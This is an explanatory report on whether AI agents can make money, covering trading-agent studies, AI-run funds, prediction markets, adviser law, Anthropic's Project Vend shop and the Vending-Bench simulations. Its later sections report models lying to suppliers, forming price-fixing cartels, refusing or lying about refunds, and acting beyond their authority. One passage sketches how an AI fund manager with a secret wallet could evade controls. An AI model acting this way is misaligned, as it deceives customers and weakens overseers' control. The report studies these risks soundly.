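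What the agents traded depended heavily on which contracts the prompt highlighted. DXAP offered about 100 contracts, and the prompt highlighted nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in those nine, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had chosen at random. Price moves alone are unlikely to explain this, because agents chose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 290 times and the fourth-biggest, which was not, 160 times, though the two were in nearly the same market situation. This comparison is the paper's cleanest causal result, and it means that whoever designs the prompt influences where the money goes.

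In a related DXRG test, which Barton and colleagues summarise, researchers swapped the coins' names but left the market data unchanged. Models picked coins with animal names more often, even when their explanations cited only the data.

The authors make most of what they call the capture gap. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. It sounds as if the agents found good trades and then threw the gains away. But random prices would do much the same. If a price moves at random with a typical hourly move of σ, the chance that it touches a gain of g within T hours is roughly

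2 × (1 − Φ(g / (σ√T)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With g = 3%, T = 24 and the volatility of each of the six groups, the average comes to about 42%. Reaching a 3% gain is therefore no sign of a good choice. The agents also held positions for only about two hours at the median, so many of the gains may have come after they had got out.

A fixed rule to sell at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would still have improved the result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules tested would have made the fleet profitable.

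### Whether a better model would trade better

Nearly all the DXAP agents ran on one cheap model, Qwen3.7-plus. To test whether a stronger model would do better, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models. They measured how far each choice fell short of the best result available in hindsight. All three models fell short by about 2.6% on average, with no measurable difference between them. When they removed the option of staying out of the market, the models' picks ranked no better than chance.

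Claude was more consistent than the Qwen models. When asked the same question three times, it changed its trade in 35% of the situations, while they changed theirs in 90% or more. Claude also cost about 25 times as much as Qwen3.7-plus, at $203.61 against $8.25 for the whole test, or 49 cents against 2 cents a decision. An agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes would spend about $47 a day on Claude, so with a $10,000 account it would need to gain nearly 0.5% a day to cover that.

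The replay shows that swapping the model inside DXRG's harness gains little. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do in trading generally, because the models saw only the data in DXRG's prompt. If nothing in that data predicts the next few hours, a good trader would score the same as a poor one. Developers have also released stronger models since.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), by a different group, found a similar result with shares. In the title, beta is the return that comes from the market as a whole, and alpha is the return that skill adds. The paper tested six agents with public prices and news. Some beat a fund that tracks the American market, but their trades were no better than random picks from the same industries, and they earned as much without the headlines. Rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought.

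### Bots run by individuals

Many people now build trading agents. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who gave a Claude agent $100,000 in pretend money. The agent preferred large, steady companies when left alone, but Nesler repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. It then gained about 7% in 30 days, while the American market gained 4.5%, but it fell as much as 22% from its peak.

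Nesler also gave it about $30 of real money to bet on Kalshi, a prediction market. It did badly on sports but won about 60% of its bets on the price of bitcoin, and eventually lost all the money. A bettor can win 60% of the time and still lose money. If a bet costs 70 cents and pays $1 when it wins, the average result is 0.6 × $0.30 − 0.4 × $0.70, a loss of 10 cents.

Others report real profits. In *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, 19-year-old Dean Ahrens says that his agent helped turn $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. That may well be true, but he also mentions a single options trade that returned over 500%, and one lucky trade like that can make a small account look very successful. Ahrens is a content creator, and newspapers hear less from people whose agents lost money.

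The most spectacular claims circulate on social media, and there is little reason to believe them:

- One post, with 4.7 million views, claimed a return of 5,860% in two days on the prediction market Polymarket. According to the Los Angeles Times, another account, itself run by an AI agent, later debunked it as impossible. Similar posts have led readers to malware.
- In March 2026, a user claimed that an agent had made $43,800 overnight from $12,000, as NDTV's *X User Says AI Alert Helped Him* reports. LatestLY's *X User Says OpenClaw AI Agent Helped Him* (2026) quotes a reply that the same story, down to the time of night, had already gone round that week.
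- In October 2026, a post claimed that a student's bot had turned $68 into $750,000. NDTV Profit found no trading records behind it, and the post ended with an offer to share the software.

Platforms can also benefit from such stories. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that Polymarket paid at least ten influencers to post videos of fake wins.

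An OpenAI employee built a bot called Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 and gave it $50,000, which it could send to anyone. Within three days, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*, it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent its entire holdings, about $250,000 by its own account, and nobody stopped the transfer. The agents in DX Terminal Pro could not have made that mistake because they had no command for sending money out.

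## AI-run funds and the limits on trading profit

General AI models that trade on their own have mostly lost money, but some firms have made money from specialised trading software for decades. A quantitative (quant) fund invests clients' money using rules that a computer applies. Researchers choose the data, test the rules on past prices and set risk limits, and the software picks the trades.

In 2025, the main fund of D.E. Shaw, one of the best-known quant firms, gained 18.5%, and a fund at its rival AQR gained 19.6%, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. Citadel and Millennium, two of the largest hedge funds (private funds for institutions and the wealthy), made just over 10%. Quant funds have grown fastest in China. They manage over 2.6 trillion yuan there, about a third of the hedge fund industry, and beat human stock-pickers by more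 than 20 percentage points in 2025, as ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026) reports. (The headline means quant funds.)

This is the best evidence that machines can make money in markets, but one good year is a weak basis, and lists of top performers leave out the quant funds that did badly. It is less relevant to general AI, because a trading algorithm cannot rent a server or look for clients. A general model would have to build a trading system or get control of one.

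### Bridgewater's artificial investor

The hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates relies on AI for more of its investment reasoning than most such firms do. Its main fund, Pure Alpha, has long used computers to apply reasoning that people worked out, while in its newer AIA fund, AI generates the investment logic itself. Bridgewater began testing the strategy in late 2023 with about $100 million of Pure Alpha's money (Fortune, 2024) and launched it as a fund of about $2 billion in 2024.

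By October 2026 the AIA fund managed over $4.5 billion and had returned 13.2% a year since late 2023, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. It gained 16.4% in the first nine months of 2026, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 11.5% and the average hedge fund gained 7.25%. But Bridgewater's Pure Alpha fund, which relies on human reasoning, gained 18.4% in the same period. In 2025 Pure Alpha gained 34% and the AIA fund 11%.

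The AIA fund's record is encouraging but could still be partly luck. The test used for Alpha Arena was that S × √T should be at least 2, where S is the Sharpe ratio and T the number of years. After about 2.8 years, that requires a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. If safe investments paid 4% a year (an assumption), the fund beat them by 9.2 points, so its typical yearly swing would have to be below 7.7%. That is possible, but low for a fund with this level of return.

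The AIA fund is also far from being a general model that trades alone. About 80 people work on it, and the firm decides which AI tools to use and how to oversee them. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* says the firm also supplies cleaned economic and market data going back centuries, a private collection of written reasoning about markets, and feedback from experienced investors. Bridgewater has an interest in calling these assets irreplaceable, but its research partly supports the claim. In June 2026 its researchers reported that even the simplest parts of an investor's job were surprisingly hard for language models, and that a model they had trained to filter information did better than the leading general ones.

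Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, sees the same weakness in general models. He told Bloomberg, in the report on ThinkAdvisor, that they are good at research but can't gauge how much analysts' ratings, trades by company insiders and other influences matter to a share price.

### AI-run funds open to the public

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose own shares trade like a company's. In October 2026 fewer than six ETFs relied solely on AI, with about $30 million between them out of nearly $17 trillion in all ETFs, according to CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better*. All those it lists were ahead of the S&P 500:

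| Fund | Launch | Return to mid-October 2026 | S&P 500 over the same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINQ, large American companies | February 2026 | 23.98% | 11.0% |
| FINQ, dollar-neutral | February 2026 | 25.35% | 11.0% |
| Pacer, American shares | May 2026 | 10.34% | 5.8% |
| Pacer, global shares | May 2026 | 10.33% | 5.8% |
| Ai Funds | August 2026 | 2.7% | 1.1% |

FINQ's dollar-neutral fund has the most interesting result. A dollar-neutral fund bets as much on falling shares as on rising ones, though CNA mistakes the name for a currency hedge. A rising market should help such a fund little, so its gain must have come mostly from picking the right shares. Eight months is too short to tell whether that was skill or luck. The two Pacer funds have nearly identical returns and probably count as one piece of evidence.

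Older AI-run funds have done less well. AIEQ, the oldest AI-driven ETF, gained 23.87% in the five years to July 2026, or 4.4% a year, according to Trackinsight. An earlier survey, The Daily Upside's *AI-Run ETFs Keep Missing the Mark*, found that such funds had done little better than the average amateur investor. Those funds used older AI, so the new ones may deserve to be judged separately, but funds of every kind often do well at first and then disappoint.

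People still design these funds and decide what the AI may buy. At Ai Funds (2026), a model called BAILA chooses 40 to 60 stocks from the 1,000 most easily traded in America, reviews them weekly and can move money into cash. A registered firm runs the fund, and another, Milliman, is its sub-adviser. FINQ (2026) also lets its AI select, weight and rebalance holdings, and charges yearly fees of 0.70% and 1.25%.

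Intelligent Alpha comes closer to using general models, since language models drive its fund. Its founder, Doug Clinton, says the models have personalities to manage, like human analysts, and telling a model about its bias improves the results. In the firm's own test, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. That accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit, because a share can fall on good earnings if investors expected better. YCharts listed the fund's assets at $21.57 million in January 2026 and its fee at 0.69%, which would bring in about $149,000 a year before expenses.

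### Forecasting better than people, but not better than prices

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate comparison, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

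A trader has to beat the market price, which is harder than beating a human forecaster. The price of a contract on a prediction market already combines what many people know, and many of them now have AI too. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%. A trader who also estimates 70% has no reason to buy, even if the estimate is accurate.

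ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. In July 2026 its organisers announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate and none was demonstrably better. That comparison is rather harsh on the entries, because it uses prices from ten days after the ones the forecasters were given in their instructions. Even against the older prices, though, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied those prices.

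There is at least one exception. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from Bridgewater's lab, reports an average squared error of 0.075 for an AI that could see market prices, compared with 0.096 for the prices alone. Bridgewater's money and data may have helped. Only some forecasting sites use real money, though, so a forecast that is more accurate than the market price may earn nothing.

### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

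A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose money by following the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, as Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*. The rule sizes bets to make money grow as fast as possible, assuming the forecast is exactly right.

Their example has three possible outcomes, and a contract on each pays $1 if that outcome happens. With $1 to spend, a Kelly bettor puts 64 cents on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C, in line with the forecast:

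| Outcome | Price | Forecast | True chance | Contracts bought | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0.80 | 64% | 10% | 0.8 | −$0.56 |
| B | $0.10 | 32% | 10% | 3.2 | $0 |
| C | $0.10 | 4% | 80% | 0.4 | +$0.28 |

The forecast is poor but slightly more accurate than the prices, with squared errors that add up to 0.918 compared with 0.980. Yet the bettor loses an average of 28 cents per dollar spent.

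Gu and colleagues prove that another rule avoids this. The bettor should trade in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, for example 2 × (forecast − price) contracts. Here that means selling 0.32 of A, buying 0.44 of B and selling 0.12 of C, for an expected profit of 14 cents. In general, under this rule,

expected profit = accuracy advantage + disagreement with the market − price impact

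where the accuracy advantage is the difference between the squared errors (0.062 in the example), the disagreement is the squared distance between forecast and prices (0.078), and the price impact is what the trader loses by moving prices (zero here). The disagreement term is never negative, so in a market with enough trading, a more accurate forecaster always has a positive expected profit.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can also profit. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 50 cents, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%, the forecast is off by 30 percentage points and the price by only 10. Buying the contract still gains 10 cents on average.

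The researchers tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Most models lost money. The highest returns were 38.9% for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 26.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the bets would not have moved prices.

They then gave Gemini 3 $200 in real money to trade on Kalshi. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so a few trades produced much of the gain. The Sharpe ratio was 3.35, and the earlier test gives 3.35 × √(26/365), or about 0.9, well short of 2, although the researchers' own 90% interval for the ratio, 0.9 to 6.12, is above zero. They present the trial as a check that the rule can work with real fees and prices, and it did. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which benefits when more people trade.

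The cost of inference could easily have cancelled the profit. The agent made 1,605 forecasts and earned a profit of $160.67. At an assumed ten cents per forecast, inference would have cost $160.50.

Other real-money results are mixed. Hindustan Times reports that the start-up FutureSearch let its AI bet $100,000 on Kalshi and was up 6% after about three months. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Fair bets return the original stake on average, so a bettor with no skill would have at most a 35 in 1.94 million chance of doing that, about 1 in 55,000. If a million customers had tried, about 18 might have succeeded by luck. Few people gamble that recklessly, so skill probably played a part, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a typical return would not have been reported.

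### Large orders, capacity and rivals

Even a genuine edge has a limited size. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, but every 1,000 contracts that the trader buys push the price up by one cent. (These numbers are invented.) For n contracts, the expected profit is

$0.10 × n − $0.000005 × n²

| Contracts bought | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
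| 1,000 | $505 | $600 | $95 |
| 10,000 | $5,500 | $6,000 | $500 |
| 20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

The opportunity is worth at most $500, whether the trader has $10,000 or $10 billion. Fund managers use the word "capacity" for the amount of money a strategy can absorb. Strategies that trade shares and currencies have far more capacity than those that trade in prediction markets, but large funds still reach the limit. Bridgewater limited new investment in Pure Alpha and returned some money to clients, hoping that a smaller fund would earn higher returns.

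Rivals reduce the profit further. When several traders find the same underpriced contract, the first to buy it raises the price for the others. ChinaTechNews expects excess returns to become harder to earn in China as quant funds crowd the market. Over 6,000 new quant products appeared there in 2025.

AI makes it easier for rivals to catch up. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one person can build a leading forecaster with so little time and money, its advantage is unlikely to last. An AI company could keep an edge longer by trading with an unreleased model, at least until competitors caught up.

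### From $10,000 to $1 billion

An AI that starts with a small stake of its own would need a very long time to become rich by trading. If it reinvests everything and earns a yearly return r, growing $10,000 to $1 billion takes

years = ln(100,000) / ln(1 + r)

| Yearly return | Years needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 121 |
| 13.2%, the AIA fund's average | 93 |
| 20% | 63 |
| 100% | 17 |

The $200 Kalshi account could not keep growing by 80% every 26 days. At that rate it would pass $1 billion in less than two years, and the markets it traded in would run out of people to bet against long before then. The same capacity limit makes the higher rates in the table unrealistic, because an agent that might double $10,000 in a year would find it much harder to double $500 million.

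Managing other people's money is much faster. Hedge funds have traditionally charged 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. With $1 billion from clients and a gain of 10%, the manager earns

2% × $1 billion + 20% × $100 million = $40 million

in one year, before paying staff and other costs. To earn that from its own capital at the same 10%, it would need $400 million. In a year without any gain, the manager still collects $20 million. Raising the money therefore matters more than having an edge, at least until clients lose patience.

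Estimated fee income differs widely between existing AI-run funds. At a fee of 0.70%, the $30 million in AI-only ETFs would bring in about $210,000 a year. At the traditional hedge fund rate and a 13.2% return, the $4.5 billion in Bridgewater's AIA fund would bring in about $209 million, though Bridgewater's actual fees may differ. The ETFs have had better returns lately, but Bridgewater had 50 years of history and relationships with large investors before its AI began trading.

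A strong record can attract money quickly. Ubiquant, a Chinese quant firm, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund within hours. But financial advisers told CNA that the AI-only ETFs' short records and above-average fees may put investors off, and one said his clients were not asking for funds in which AI makes the decisions. An unknown AI with no firm behind it would presumably have even more trouble persuading investors.

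### What American law requires of a manager

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of giving paid advice on securities such as shares and bonds, which includes managing a fund. Large advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and small ones with a state. Advisers that manage only private funds, with less than $150 million in assets managed in the United States, can avoid full SEC registration but still have to file reports.

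A registered adviser must put its clients' interests first, disclose its owners, fees and conflicts of interest on a public form, and appoint a compliance officer. SEC staff can inspect its books. If the adviser controls clients' money or securities, it generally has to keep them with a bank, broker or similar custodian. Separate rules cover funds that trade futures and many other derivatives.

Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP* gives the filing details for one part of the AIA fund. It is a Cayman Islands partnership with $3.3 billion in gross assets, 14 owners, a minimum investment of $10 million and a yearly audit, and the filing lists Bridgewater as its adviser. The fund uses an exemption for private funds that sell only to institutions and very wealthy people. An ETF sells to the general public, so the ETF itself must also register and have a board of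 directors.

The Act defines a "person" as a human being or a company, so an AI model cannot register in its own name. A firm has to register and answer for what the model does. Clients' money stays in accounts that belong to the fund, and the firm collects the fees. Bridgewater's AI can influence where $4.5 billion goes, but it has no directable money as long as people control withdrawals and can overrule its trades.

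An AI fund manager with a secret wallet could try to get around this by filling the wallet with an obscure coin and then using clients' money to buy the same coin, which would push up the price. The trick works best with assets that few people trade, so a rule like the one at Ai Funds, which limits BAILA to the 1,000 most easily traded American shares, would make it difficult.

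## Project Vend and the simulated vending business

Unlike a trader, who has to beat other traders, a shopkeeper only needs customers who will pay more than the goods cost. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic saw the shop as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources, and warned that more autonomous AIs may one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

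The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had instructions to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products and dealt with customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. Andon Labs' employees stocked the shelves and charged the shop by the hour.

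Part of the business was simulated. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling the agent. The goods and customers were real, though nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic.

### How the first shop lost money

The agent was good at finding suppliers, even for unusual requests such as Dutch chocolate milk, but bad at setting prices. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent could have made $85 but only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero although the same drink was free from a fridge next to the shop. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and then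 priced them below what it had paid.

Employees also talked the agent into discounts, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. A 25% discount leaves a profit only on goods that cost the shop less than 75% of the normal price. After an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

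For a while, the agent told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. This was evidently a mistake, but it points to a weakness in the control of any AI shopkeeper, because whoever tells customers where to pay can redirect the income. An agent with its own account could have directed customers to it and collected the money before the owner noticed.

The agent began behaving strangely on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then concluded that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic does not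 know what caused this or how the agent recovered.

### Better tools, a checklist and an AI boss

The second phase went much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Sales were still small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

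Anthropic considers fixed procedures one of the most useful changes. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, the agent now had to check both with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. The inventory system also showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let the agent collect money before it ordered anything. A second agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser engraver that Andon Labs had bought.

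The AI "CEO" was less successful. Anthropic called it Seymour Cash and had it set sales targets and approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost more than discounts. In a hypothetical sale of a $20 T-shirt that cost the shop $12, a 20% discount would cut the profit from $8 to $4, while a full refund would turn it into a $12 loss if the customer kept the shirt.

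Seymour Cash approved close to 90% of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and turned down more than a hundred. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared the same blind spots. An AI supervisor that runs on the same model as the agent it oversees is a weak safeguard, because it tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

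It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees gradually grew tired of asking for discounts. Fewer requests would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing.

### Onions, a security guard and the *Wall Street Journal*

The improved shop still agreed to things that a careful manager would have refused. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference in cash. The agent had found wholesale prices between $0.50 and $0.80. If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would owe

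400 × ($0.80 − $0.65) = $60

and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, so it had no reason to expect a profit. The contract was also illegal, because the United States banned trading in onion futures in 1958. Seymour Cash cancelled it after another employee pointed this out.

When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases Claudius backed down as soon as someone corrected it, but it relied on a customer who knew the law and was willing to point out the problem.

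Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and failed after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were trying to get free goods, so the trial is a poor guide to normal trade, though a better one to what happens when customers learn that a shopkeeper is easy to fool. Customers would probably learn this in any shop open to the public.

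### What the agent could do with the money

Even in the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no payment interface, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The agent had no way to send money to an account of its own, so its directable money was zero, but it could still lose money through discounts, refunds and bad prices. Human approval protects the money only if the person is willing to refuse a purchase. If the agent in the newsroom also had to buy through a person, then a person must have placed the order for the PlayStation.

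The organisers supplied the capital. It is unclear whether the second phase made money after all costs, because Anthropic's report does not mention the inference cost of three agents, two of which sometimes talked all night, or put a price on the time employees spent getting the agents out of trouble.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Before the office shop opened, Andon Labs built a simulated one. One purpose, according to *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), was to test whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many dangerous scenarios. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. A model might forget an order or misread a delivery date, and it rarely recovered.

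In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the simulation, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Unsold stock doesn't count towards the score, which is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs.

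Andon Labs made this version harder after its experience with real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or agree to sell one thing and then switch to another. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

Buying cheaply matters a great deal, as a simple calculation shows. The profit on a product each day is

(price − cost) × number sold

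Suppose the machine sells ten cans a day at $2 each. If each can costs $1, the daily profit is $10. A model that bargains the cost down by 40% makes $14 a day, and one that pays 40% more makes $6. Andon Labs finds that the best models get good prices from suppliers and work at a steady rate all year.

### From $5,500 to $16,500

The record has tripled in about a year. The first figure below comes from Futurism, and the last comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on the November standings by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The others come from Andon Labs.

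| Model | In the lead | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

Some of the gains between models are too small to mean much. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of $2,094 either way. The overall rise is much larger than these margins.

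Inference takes only a small part of the income. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the inference cost of one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428. After subtracting the initial $500 and the inference cost, Astra made $14,205 and Sol made $13,824. Sol therefore earns nearly as much, and an owner with many machines could run it for about an eighth of the price.

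The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate, calculated by Andon Labs, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in the year. The best model has reached about a quarter of that. Before Gemini 4 appeared, Andon Labs found that the record score was trending up by $822 a month. At that rate, it would reach $63,000 around the middle of 2031. But the record rose by about $1,300 a month between July and November 2026, so it may well reach that level sooner.

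Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, possibly because long reasoning filled its memory and made it summarise, and so forget, more often.

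A profit in the simulation also doesn't guarantee a profit in the real world. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and run them for real money. One of these businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

### Lies, price-fixing and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs also reads what the models write to suppliers, customers and each other. Much of this evidence comes from the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models run vending machines at the same location. The models can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score.

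Price-fixing, an agreement between competitors to keep prices high, is illegal in the United States and many other countries. Sellers in the Arena have a reason to do it because customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, an unofficial website about Claude. The model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

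Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after one such agreement. If a can costs $1 and sells for $1.50, a 34% rise takes the price to $2.01 and roughly doubles the profit on each can. The model considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid it, and went ahead.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5's reasoning is stronger evidence. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a rival dependent on it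 for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs calls this power-seeking. The model did seek power over a competitor, but it did so for its assigned task, which is different from trying to escape human control.

Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic had announced a few days before this became public that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, since a model may be honest in most situations and still cheat when it is instructed that only its bank balance counts, as it is in these games.

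The models made many false statements to suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought only from them and got 40% off, though it had also ordered from their competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival offers, broke truces with competitors and ignored refund requests.

Models also make honest mistakes about prices, so Andon Labs' September report counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Several cases clearly meet this test. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged. In another run, it quoted prices that its supplier had refused to give it, and a new supplier matched them. Human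 buyers bluff about rival offers too, but few would also write down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, as Grok 4.7 did in its notes.

Customers could also lose money. Andon Labs lists lying about refunds among the practices it had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Opus 5.5 refused to give refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused to give most of them.

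### Whether cheating paid

These are the average balances of eight models when they ran a machine alone, next to what Andon Labs and others reported about their conduct:

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented offers, fixed prices, ignored refund requests |
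| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others and fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, organised price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The models that quoted prices honestly are at the top and bottom of the table, so higher balances did not generally go with worse conduct. Among Claude models, they seemed to until Fable 5. Opus 4.7 earned more than Opus 4.6 and behaved about as badly, and then Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Fable 5 returned to lying and collusion, but it earned less than Opus 4.7 and finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

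Some lies did bring lower prices, and not paying a refund leaves more money in the balance. The models probably differ much more in bargaining, planning and memory than in what they gain by cheating, which would explain the results in the table. Running the same model with and without a strict ban on lying would be a better test because it would hold those skills constant.

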